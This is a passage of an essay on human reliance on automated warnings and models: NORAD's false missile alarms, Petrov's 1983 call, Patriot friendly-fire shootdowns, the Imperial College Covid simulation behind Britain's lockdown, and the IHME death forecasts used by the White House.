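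Brown also told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that test data went out as real data twice in two days in March 1980. The second time, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position. NORAD had told everyone involved about that test 72 hours beforehand, so they recognised the error immediately. No forces reacted either time.

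### The chip that printed twos

The three alarms of 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so different command posts saw different numbers. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing wrong, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending out.

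At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, as the rules required, then to shut them down when the screen cleared. The false numbers then returned and also appeared at the Pentagon, where the screen at one point showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

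By then every command post believed the data was wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically triggered other measures, and the Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. The president's emergency command aircraft had also taxied into position, according to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later.

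NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred on 6 June. A software change that should have caught it did not work. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional auditors, counts the 6 June incident as another threat assessment conference, but Brown's memo and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, indicate that it stayed at the lower level. Engineers later blamed the chip but could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside this when he read it.

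NORAD changed the format of the line-check messages, added a display of outgoing messages and had its software check them for errors. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

### Who woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's national security staff and later became Defense Secretary. Gates writes that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

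Odom's own notes cast doubt on the usual November date. They record him on night-time warning calls on 3 October 1979 and 3 June 1980, and the National Security Archive quotes him calling the June one "eerie". Gates's details also fit June better. The June alarm lasted 32 minutes, long enough for three telephone calls, but officers dismissed the November alarm in under six, which hardly leaves time for them. In the story Brzezinski wants SAC to launch its bombers, and SAC was starting engines in June but apparently not in November. The figure of 2,200 consists only of twos and zeros, as a number from the faulty chip would, though 250 does not. Gates may have combined two alarms, and nobody has produced a note from the time that records the call itself.

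### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer for the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he thought the system had gone into service before it was ready. Ground radars could not have detected any missiles until some minutes later, when they showed nothing. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

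Petrov did not have the authority to launch missiles, and his superiors could have waited for the radars. Miles writes that the General Staff also dismissed the alarm quickly. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates his role by giving the popular version, in which he alone stopped the Soviets from launching nuclear missiles. But his judgement may still have mattered a great deal. The alarm came less than four weeks after the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner, at a tense point in the war scare, and nobody knows what the leadership would have done if he had told them the attack was real. Much of the story depends on interviews Petrov gave years later.

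### What one alarm is worth

The officers' doubts had a sound mathematical basis. The chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends on the *base rate*, which is how often attacks happen. Bayes's rule, which the Americans had used to score hamlets in Vietnam, shows that when attacks are extremely rare, a single alarm gives little reason to believe one is under way.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 0.8 per cent of days without one. (The last figure is close to the real rate, since four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is equivalent to one on 0.7 per cent of days.) Over ten million days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 80,000 false alarms. If the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is therefore 99 in about 80,100, or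 0.12 per cent.

A second, independent system with the same rates would detect 98 of those 99 attacks but would give a false alarm on only 640 of the 80,000 days when the first system did. When both systems sound an alarm, the chance of an attack is 98 in 738, or about 13 per cent. If only the first does, the chance is about 1 in 80,000, almost as low as before the alarm. Officers in 1979 and 1980 were usually in this second situation, with a warning from NORAD's computer but none from the satellites and radars.

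A shared fault removes the gain from a second system. On 9 November 1979 NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all displayed the attack. The data all came from one computer, though the displays may have looked like three confirmations. If two systems always give the same false alarms, the chance of an attack when both sound is still only 0.12 per cent. Even if only one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both systems, the chance drops from 13 per cent to about 1 per cent.

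The 1979 fault was in this respect more dangerous than the faulty chip, because the simulation showed every command post a coherent picture, without the contradictory numbers that helped to expose the chip's failure.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a severe crisis, an officer might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. One alarm from the same system would then raise the chance to 56 per cent. But if an independent system is working and stays silent, the same alarm would raise it to only about 1.2 per cent.

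### Good design, low tension or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. In their view, the system as a whole had worked because people had correctly evaluated the false information that the electronics produced. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, went further, telling Carter there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information.

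There is good evidence for part of this. Officers had two kinds of sensor and direct lines from some of them, and they used these to check the computer quickly. The rules also required much less evidence for a minor step than for an irreversible one. SAC's crews started their engines because of a screen that their own command post already had reason to doubt, so in that sense they did follow the machine. But starting engines did little harm, and a bomber on the ground could be lost within minutes if the warning was real. In 1954, Wohlstetter's team had recommended the same kind of low threshold for evacuating bombers, but no one applied it to launching missiles.

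Brown's "no chance" is much harder to defend. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) counted seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. Adding the alarms of 3 October and 9 November 1979 and the three in 1980 gives at least 12 that people handled correctly. If human safeguards failed one time in ten, there would still be a 28 per cent chance of 12 alarms passing without a failure. This calculation is crude, because officers came closer to being fooled by some alarms than by others, but 12 successes can't establish that failure is impossible. The record is also biased towards successes, because a false alarm that started a war might have left no historians to study it.

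In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known case against official confidence in the warning systems. He treated the alarms as "normal accidents", meaning failures that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes produce however hard people try to prevent them. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan thought that the alarms pointed to more serious problems in the design of the command system, and that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape. He also argued that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles during the alarms, or if relations had been more tense.

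The causes of the alarms fit his argument well, because all three alarms arose during activities meant to make the system more reliable. The false attack warning of November 1979 came from a test of the system. The false numbers of 3 June 1980 were sent in messages used to check the lines, and those of 6 June appeared while engineers were looking for the fault.

His point about missile tests is also reasonable, because the sensors, which had detected nothing, would have picked up a real launch. Brown put the number of Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year. If each flight lasts half an hour, an alarm as long as the one on 3 June has somewhat less than a 1 per cent chance of overlapping with one. Most tests also flew in harmless directions, so a misleading overlap would be even less likely. It was lucky, but not very surprising, that this didn't happen.

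Wright notes that low tension also helped in November 1979, but that relations worsened within months, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The June 1980 alarms came after the invasion, and officers still recognised them as false within minutes. Petrov did the same in 1983, when relations were much worse and he had less evidence from other sensors. Tension would probably matter most when the sensors disagreed or when there was no time to consult them.

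GAO was less reassuring than the senators. It wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come uncomfortably close to reacting prematurely. Neither statement means that a nuclear launch was close. But the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested to Carter about the November alarm. When journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert and raise their own, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good. GAO traced the computer system's weaknesses to divided management and to an order that NORAD use standard military computers unsuited to its work, but it blamed the false alarms themselves on faulty procedures and too few software checks. These failures were preventable, which is some evidence against the idea that such accidents are simply normal.

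Some people in the government wanted to depend less on the warning system. After the alarm of 6 June, Odom argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that American forces should be able to survive a large attack and reply at a time of the president's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". The president could then wait instead of relying on the alarm to be right. Odom also wanted an outside investigation, because he did not think the military should review the problem alone.

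Doubting a warning can also be dangerous. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled bad data so well in June would have recognised a real attack if it had come while they were receiving that data.

### When crews followed the system

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, relied on its computer's warnings and shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as a missile diving at the battery's radar. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

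Britain's military inquiry found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably not been working and that the computer's definition of a hostile missile was too broad. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew had only limited contact with anyone who could have told them about the aircraft. The crew believed a missile was heading toward them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

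Base rates should have made the crews suspicious of such warnings. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Nearly everything in the sky was therefore friendly, so even a very low rate of misclassification could be expected to get someone killed. But the Army had set Patriot up for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew that reacted slowly would die. The system worked largely automatically, and the task force found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

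The Patriot crews relied too much on their system, but most of the responsibility lies with the people who designed the procedures and training. SAC's controllers could have the bombers' engines started and then spend several minutes checking the warning. The Patriot crews had no comparable intermediate step, because the action they had to take within a minute was to fire. The task force recommended more human control over the system's main actions. More control would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the people in the battery had also had another source of information about what was flying towards them.

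## The Imperial College simulation and Britain's first lockdown

British ministers heard about a computer model's output second-hand, but they had a few weeks in March 2020 to act on it, whereas the Patriot crews had about a minute. People usually credit or blame a simulation run at Imperial College London for the country's first Covid-19 lockdown. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) presented its results on 16 March, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced the lockdown a week later.

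### An imaginary Britain

The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had written the program, now called CovidSim, years earlier to plan for an influenza pandemic. It is *individual-based*, meaning it follows imaginary people one by one instead of keeping totals of the sick and the healthy. The program spreads these people across a map according to real population density. It groups them into households using census data, assigns the children to schools, and gives the adults workplaces at realistic commuting distances. Then it introduces some infections and simulates their spread in short time steps.

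At each step, a person who has not had the virus can catch it at home, at school or work, or from someone in the wider community, where the risk falls with distance. In simplified form, the chance of catching it during a step of length Δt is

P(infection) = 1 − e^(−(h + w + c) × Δt)

where h, w and c are the rates of infection from those three sources. The computer draws a random number to settle whether the infection happens. Symptoms follow after about five days, and the person becomes infectious half a day before them. Some people then go into hospital or die, with odds that depend on age, and the rest recover and are immune for the time being. Ferguson's team set the contact rates so that each of the three sources caused about a third of infections.

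The simulation represents a policy as a change in people's contacts. Under "social distancing of the entire population", for example, contacts outside home, school and work fall by 75 per cent, workplace contacts fall by 25 per cent, and contacts at home rise by 25 per cent.

The most important input was the *basic reproduction number*, R₀, which is how many people one case infects when nobody is immune. The team used 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die and 4.4 per cent would need hospital treatment. They also assumed that 30 per cent of hospital patients would need intensive care, based on early reports from Britain, China and Italy, and that half of those in intensive care would die, based on the opinion of clinical experts.

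For the total number of deaths, the households and commuting distances hardly mattered. A textbook formula gives the share of people, z, who catch a virus that nobody tries to avoid:

z = 1 − e^(−R₀ × z)

With R₀ at 2.4, z, the share of the population eventually infected, is 88 per cent. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so about 57 million would catch the virus, and 0.9 per cent of them, or about 515,000, would die. The simulation gave 510,000. The close match is partly luck, since only 81 per cent of the simulated population caught the virus, but anyone who accepted the R₀ and the fatality rate had to accept a death toll of roughly that size.

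The simulation was more useful for comparing policies. *Mitigation* meant slowing the epidemic without stopping it, and *suppression* meant pushing the reproduction number below 1 so that cases fell. The results below are for an R₀ of 2.4. The ranges reflect different thresholds for government action, from 60 to 400 new intensive-care cases a week.

| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak intensive-care beds (about 5,000 available) |
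|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Best mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s for a few months | About 250,000 | About 60,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 over two years | 9,700–11,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 over two years | 1,200–5,700 |
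| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700–39,000 over two years | 1,200–4,900 |

Ferguson and colleagues thought their most significant conclusion was that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals many times over. They recommended suppression as "the only viable strategy at the current time". The simulation alone could not support that recommendation, and the team had written that they did not consider the ethical or economic implications.

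The Imperial College team did not simulate the lockdown that Britain adopted. Even under the strictest package of measures it simulated, most people still went to work, and the team distinguished that package from "a complete lockdown".

### Why 510,000 was a scenario

Ferguson's team projected 510,000 deaths in a scenario with no control measures and no spontaneous changes in behaviour, which they called "unlikely". Elsewhere they wrote that such changes were highly likely even if the government did nothing. The figure does not appear in the report's summary. Because Britain did act, the actual death toll does not show that the projection was wrong.

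But a hurried reader could easily make the mistake, because "we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths" comes several sentences after the condition in the same paragraph. The 510,000 figure also left out anyone who would die because the hospitals were full, and it came without a range for the fatality rate, which the team thought could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. Scaling the total in proportion gives about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. The advice didn't depend on the exact number, because with 36 times as many intensive-care patients as beds, even a large error would have left the hospitals overwhelmed.

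### What ministers knew in March

Ministers had access to a warning of half a million possible deaths before *Report 9*. Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists* reports that on 2 March SPI-M, the government's committee of epidemic modellers, warned of more than 500,000 deaths. The teams at Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had also each estimated about 250,000 deaths under mitigation.

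The plan was still mitigation. According to the BBC, Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, later said that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. That belief may be the clearest case of over-reliance in the episode, and it came before *Report 9*. Controlling an epidemic that precisely requires knowing how far it has spread, and Britain was testing very few people. Hospital figures lag infections by two or three weeks. If infections double every three and a half days, they grow 16-fold in two weeks.

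Vallance chaired SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, with the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. According to its minutes, SAGE estimated on 10 March that Britain had perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 cases and was four to five weeks behind Italy. On 13 March it accepted that there were more cases than it had thought and that the country might be further along in its epidemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* judges that by that day it was clear the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates, and that merely slowing the virus risked overwhelming the health service. The BBC's Pym notes that, in the Inquiry's view, containment had failed by 12 March, but the experts did not advise a change because they did not know how far the virus had spread.

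Hospital data changed the argument in the same few days. Based on experience in Italy and Britain, Ferguson and colleagues now expected twice the intensive-care demand assumed in earlier plans, and the health service was becoming more certain of how many beds it could add. The finding that hospitals could not cope was therefore new, although the estimate of deaths under mitigation was about two weeks old.

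Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, later told a parliamentary committee that he and others warned Johnson on 14 March that the existing plan would lead to disaster and that he would have to lock down. On 16 March SAGE advised further social distancing as soon as possible, and Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and whole households to quarantine if anyone in them was ill. He announced school closures on 18 March and pub closures on 20 March. By 23 March SAGE estimated that the number of intensive-care patients was doubling every three to four days, and Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

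Ferguson was only indirectly involved in these decisions. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the Inquiry that he had no meetings or discussions with ministers at any point in the pandemic. Whitty and Vallance carried SAGE's conclusions to ministers. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's full report on these decisions, found that SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view, left out dissent and only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were. Vallance's private notes describe Johnson struggling as late as July with doubling times, the concept in epidemic modelling that a prime minister most needed to understand in March.

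*Report 9* therefore mostly confirmed a change of policy that had begun before its publication. The report states that its results had informed policy in the preceding weeks, which is fair, since Imperial had been sending work to SAGE throughout. But hospital data and foreign news also pointed towards a lockdown. One senior minister told the BBC's *Covid* that the scenes from hospitals in Lombardy were the moment "we knew that it was inevitable". Italy had locked down on 9 March and Spain announced its lockdown on 14 March, both before the report came out. Without Imperial's work, Britain would probably still have locked down that month, perhaps some days later.

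The agreement between the modelling groups was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Leon Danon, a modeller on the committee, told the Inquiry that researchers from Imperial and the London School dominated it, and that this made its advice less robust. Both groups relied on much the same early data from China, so they could make the same error, as the American command posts did in 1979 when one computer supplied all their screens.

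John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine told the Inquiry that the committee was also slow to model lockdowns in detail, because it was unclear whether they were politically acceptable. Ministers, meanwhile, were waiting to hear what the scientists thought necessary.

### Testing the simulation

Ferguson admitted in March 2020 that the program consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented code, more than 13 years old. After Imperial released a tidied version, software engineers complained that two runs with the same starting settings could give different results. This defect makes errors harder to find, but it matters less for the published results, because an epidemic simulation depends on random draws anyway and its users look at the pattern over many runs.

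*CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provided the files other scientists needed to reproduce the published tables. The files received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent researcher reruns the code behind a paper. The rerun gave numbers mostly within 5 per cent of the originals. This rules out the suspicion that the tables were an accident of bad programming, but it doesn't show that the figures in them were correct.

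Edeling and colleagues (2021) tested how much CovidSim's results depended on its 940 inputs and found the results sensitive mainly to 19 of them. The most influential included the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before cases isolated, and how well social distancing worked. Uncertainty in the inputs could grow up to threefold in the output. The simulation matched recorded deaths poorly even after the researchers allowed for this, so they concluded that uncertainty about its structure and the chosen scenario also mattered.

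The simulation modelled infection at home, at school, at work and in the community, but did not represent care homes separately. *Report 9* assumed that 9.3 per cent of infected people over 80 would die. Imperial College London's *COVID-19 in England* later estimated that 10.4 per cent of infected people over 80 living outside care homes died, compared with 35.9 per cent of infected care-home residents. The original figure was therefore a good estimate for people outside care homes but far too low for residents.

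Rice and colleagues (2020) reran CovidSim and found that it would have forecast the first wave well with an R₀ of about 3.5. A rough formula shows why this matters so much. If each case infects R others after an average of T days,

doubling time ≈ T × ln 2 / ln R

Ferguson's team used a generation time (T) of 6.5 days. At that value, infections double every 5.1 days if R is 2.4 and every 3.6 days if R is 3.5. The faster rate fits the intensive-care figures SAGE had by 23 March. *Report 9* was too optimistic about the speed of the epidemic, although critics often call it alarmist.

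The suppression results can be checked against events because Britain adopted those measures and more. With all four measures in force, the simulation projected between 8,700 and 39,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years. Imperial later put the death toll in England's first wave alone at 36,700. Britain may have acted later than the table allowed for, which would explain some of the gap, and the faster spread probably explains much of the rest.

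Rice and colleagues also found that closing schools could increase the total number of deaths. *Report 9* had already shown this effect. Adding school closures to its best mitigation policy further reduced peak demand on hospitals, but cut total deaths by only about 30 per cent instead of 50, a difference of roughly 100,000 people. Closing schools for three months mostly prevents infections among the young, so more people are still susceptible when schools reopen, and the next wave reaches older people. This holds only if the measures end before a vaccine arrives. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, so people who avoided infection in the spring often gained lasting protection rather than a few months' delay.

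### Voluntary caution and Sweden

A more serious criticism than the state of the code is that people protect themselves without orders. Many Britons were already staying at home before 23 March, and a model that leaves this out will overstate how many lives the government's orders saved. Ferguson's reply, quoted by Hallett, is that very few models predict such changes in behaviour because nobody understands them well enough to put numbers on them. That is a fair defence of the simulation, but it does not justify subtracting the real death toll from 510,000 and calling the difference "lives saved by lockdown".

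Critics often point to Sweden, which never imposed a general lockdown. Scaling the projection of 510,000 British deaths to Sweden's population gives about 80,000, and Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 by the end of July 2020. But Sweden still banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved upper secondary schools and universities to remote teaching, and Swedes cut their contacts considerably. Sweden also had about ten times as many deaths per head as Norway, which acted sooner and more strictly.

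Sweden shows that a country can bring a first wave down without ordering everyone to stay at home. This is evidence against the claim that only compulsion works, but *Report 9* did not make that claim. It specified how far contacts would fall and how many households would comply, and the simulation's results did not depend on whether people acted out of fear, courtesy or legal obligation.

### The chart with 4,000 deaths a day

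Hallett found that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenarios throughout the pandemic. Whitty told the Inquiry that scenarios "were not presented as predictions, but they were often interpreted as predictions". Vallance said the government often asked questions that were too detailed for the evidence, and that requests to test very specific policies overwhelmed the modelling committee.

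When Johnson announced a second lockdown for England on 31 October 2020, Vallance showed a chart of possible winter deaths, with curves from several modelling groups. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, passed 4,000 deaths a day, about four times the spring peak. The curves were draft worst-case scenarios from early October, which assumed that the government would take no further action.

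Unlike the 510,000 figure, this curve already contradicted the data when the public saw it. It showed about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the real figure was below 300. Some local restrictions had tightened in the meantime, but they could explain little of the gap because deaths follow infections by several weeks. Somebody should have compared the curve with the latest death figures before putting it on television. A few days later, the statistics regulator called on the government to publish the data and assumptions behind such figures.

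The chart probably did not cause the lockdown. SAGE had recommended a short "circuit breaker" lockdown on 21 September, before anyone drew these curves, and hospital admissions were rising fast. The chart's main use was to persuade the public, and it did the modellers lasting harm. When deaths did not reach 4,000 a day, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers as if they had predicted that number. Daily deaths still averaged more than 1,200 in January 2021, after the more infectious Alpha variant had spread.

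### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 people?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings in November 2025, with the verdict "too little, too late". It defended the decision of 23 March to lock down but held that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that earlier restrictions might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The Inquiry estimates that the delay led to about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, which Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, gives as 48 per cent of first-wave deaths.

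This number also came from a model. Johnston traces it to Ferguson's team, and ITV News' *Covid* (2021) reported the same figure from Imperial four years before the Inquiry did. Knock and other Imperial researchers (2021) fitted a model to data on infections, hospital patients and deaths in each English region, then reran it with different lockdown dates. Because they fitted it to what had happened, it is better grounded than *Report 9*, but nobody can check its results for other lockdown dates against events.

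Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, longstanding critics of lockdowns, complain that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. The statistician Simon Wood calls the claim of about 20,000 avoidable deaths "rather questionable". He used daily deaths and the usual time between infection and death to work out when the people who died had caught the virus. By his estimate, fatal infections in Britain were already falling before the lockdown began, and in Sweden they started to fall at almost the same time. He and a colleague reached the same conclusion when they redid Imperial's own study.

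The disagreement is largely about how much sooner infections would have peaked with an earlier lockdown. Suppose infections doubled every four days until the peak. If an earlier lockdown had brought the peak forward by seven days, it would have cut deaths by about 70 per cent. If infections were going to peak on 18 March anyway, a lockdown on 16 March would have brought the peak forward by only two days and cut deaths by about 30 per cent at most. Both estimates assume that growth in infections stopped suddenly, but it actually slowed more gradually.

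Wood's evidence concerns fatal infections, which were mostly among the old. The government had urged older people to be especially careful from 16 March, so their infections may have started falling earlier than those in the rest of the population. But his result still makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to the legal order of 23 March. Acting a week earlier would very probably have saved thousands of lives, because the epidemic was growing so fast. The number is much less certain than the Inquiry's summary suggests, because the summary gives no range. An earlier version of Imperial's analysis estimated that deaths would have fallen from 36,700 to 15,700, with a 95 per cent range of 8,900 to 26,800, which means between about 10,000 and 28,000 lives saved.

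## The IHME death forecasts and the White House in spring 2020

British ministers mostly heard about scenarios, but the White House also had a forecast. On 26 March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began publishing forecasts of deaths and hospital demand for every American state to help hospitals prepare. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) said that planners needed to know the most likely course of the epidemic but would want to plan for the higher values in the range.

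### Fitting a bell curve

The first IHME model simulated no infections. The team assumed that daily deaths in each place would follow a bell-shaped curve, and took its shape from places already past their peak. At first that meant Wuhan. By mid-April the team was also using 19 cities in Italy and Spain, according to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*. The formula for cumulative deaths was

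D(t) = (p / 2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

where D(t) is the share of the population that has died by day t, p is the share that will have died by the end, β is the day when daily deaths peak, and α sets how steeply the curve rises and falls. The function erf climbs smoothly from −1 to 1, so D climbs from 0 to p. Daily deaths are the slope of that curve:

d(t) = (p × α / √π) × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

The formula depends only on the square of t − β, so it gives the same number of daily deaths ten days after the peak as ten days before it. The predicted decline must therefore be as fast as the rise, with half of all deaths coming before the peak.

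Real epidemics may not behave like this. If each case infects 2.4 others before people take precautions and 0.9 afterwards, deaths fall about eight times more slowly than they rose.

The American figures show the problem clearly. IHME put the national peak at 15 April. CNN's *The Situation Room* (2020) reported more than 770 new deaths on 31 March, 15 days before that, so a symmetric curve would have brought deaths back to roughly 770 a day by 30 April. Totals in Legal Planet's *Are the Coronavirus Models Too Pessimistic?* (2020) imply that about 1,700 people a day died in the week to 2 May. Legal Planet also gives about 30,000 deaths by 14 April. Doubling that gives 60,000, almost exactly the total IHME was forecasting that week. (The match is partly luck, because the national forecast added together state curves with different peaks.)

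The height of a bell curve is also hard to predict from early deaths. Suppose two epidemics follow perfect bell curves. Each has about 27 deaths on day 0, 105 on day 5 and 330 on day 10, and their daily counts never differ by more than 4 per cent in that time. One peaks on day 30 and kills 60,000 people, while the other peaks on day 41 and kills 285,000.

Early American data could not show which kind of curve the country was on, so the forecast depended heavily on the curve shape borrowed from other places. The team adjusted that shape for how soon each place had closed schools and businesses, restricted travel and told people to stay at home. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, objected that this treated such measures as equally effective everywhere. China had imposed stricter measures than other countries, after only 17 deaths.

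### The totals from March to May

The United States had recorded about 156,000 COVID-19 deaths by 4 August. The forecasts below come from IHME's announcements (2020), Ross's KQED article *Researchers Lower Fatality Projections in Coronavirus Model Used by White House* (2020), and the World Economic Forum (2020).

| Published | Expected deaths by early August | 95 per cent range | Did the range include 156,000? |
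|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 | Yes |
| Early April | 93,531 | 39,966–177,866 | Yes |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431–136,401 | No |
| 13 April | 68,841 | 30,188–175,965 | Yes |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 | No |
| 29 April | 72,400 | 59,300–114,200 | No |
| 4 May (new method) | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 | Yes |
| 10 May | 137,184 | 102,783–223,489 | Yes |

IHME's first range barely included the eventual death toll. A month later, with much more data, IHME was much more confident but less accurate. The top of its 29 April range was more than 40,000 deaths too low, and US deaths passed the central estimate within about a week.

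In mid-April, IHME, Northeastern University and Columbia University all forecast too few deaths by 18 April. IHME expected 34,000, Northeastern 36,000 and Columbia 31,000. Legal Planet gives the actual figure as 39,000.

### How often deaths fell outside the range

The actual number of deaths should fall outside a 95 per cent range about one time in 20. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, checked IHME's forecasts of the next day's deaths in each state. On the four days from 30 March to 2 April, actual deaths fell outside the range in 73, 67, 76 and 51 per cent of states. The forecasts that missed were mostly too high on 30 March and mostly too low on 31 March. More recent data did not help much. For 1 April, the range forecast three days ahead contained the actual number in 43 per cent of states, while the range forecast one day ahead did so in only 24 per cent.

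This test is harsh in one respect, because states report deaths unevenly and a backlog in one office can make a next-day forecast wrong without changing the total for August. But a 95 per cent range is supposed to allow for that kind of noise.

During April the ranges became much wider. On the days Marchant and colleagues could check, the actual number of deaths then fell within the range in 74 to 100 per cent of states. The central forecasts were no more accurate than before. The ranges captured more of the outcomes because they were wider, which also made them less useful for deciding how many ventilators to order.

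Jewell and colleagues thought even the wide ranges were too narrow, because they did not account for the possibility that the bell curve itself was wrong. They pointed to New York, where IHME forecast 10,243 deaths on 27 March and 15,546 three days later. By 4 May the forecast was 32,132, above the top of both earlier ranges.

### The briefing of 31 March

Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, presented several models to the public on 31 March. She thanked modellers at Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial College. Imperial's *Report 9* had projected 2.2 million American deaths if nobody did anything. Birx said the toll would be 100,000 to 200,000 with social distancing. The White House's published range went up to 240,000, according to PBS's *Trump warns of 'rough' times ahead with new projected pandemic death toll* (2020).

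Birx then turned to the IHME model. Its central forecast at the time was about 84,000 deaths, below the bottom of the White House range. KQED's article mistakenly attributes the 240,000 figure to IHME.

President Trump had talked of reopening the country around Easter, but two days before the briefing he extended the distancing guidelines to 30 April. CNN's Dana Bash reported that Birx and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, had persuaded him in a private presentation that included the warning of 100,000 to 200,000 deaths. Bash also reported that he had seen polls in favour of waiting, so the models may not have been the only reason. Still, the link between the projection and the president's decision is unusually direct. The amount of reliance looks reasonable, because the advice rested on several models and a wide range that included the toll in early August.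 The toll passed 240,000 in November.

### Why people liked the IHME display

Birx told reporters that the IHME model gave "the most detail of the time course". Officials badly needed that detail. Ned Lamont, the governor of Connecticut, told CNN the same day that his state had about 975 ventilators, had ordered 1,500 more and had received 50. A national range of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths was no use to a governor who needed to know how many patients would arrive in his state and in which week. IHME published estimates of both for free and kept updating them. In April it described its forecasts as the only regularly updated ones available state by state.

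The charts showed a central line running through a shaded band to the forecast end of the epidemic. Jewell and colleagues called this appearance of certainty "seductive" and suggested that showing only the band would make the uncertainty more obvious. The first forecast was also good news, with deaths nationwide falling below ten a day by early June. A model that simulated transmission would have raised the awkward question of what would happen when people went back to work.

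Birx herself thought the forecast might be too gloomy. She explained that it applied the experience of New York and New Jersey to other states, and she hoped those states would do better (Charles, 2020, *Models Of Epidemic Predict Huge U.S. Death Toll*).

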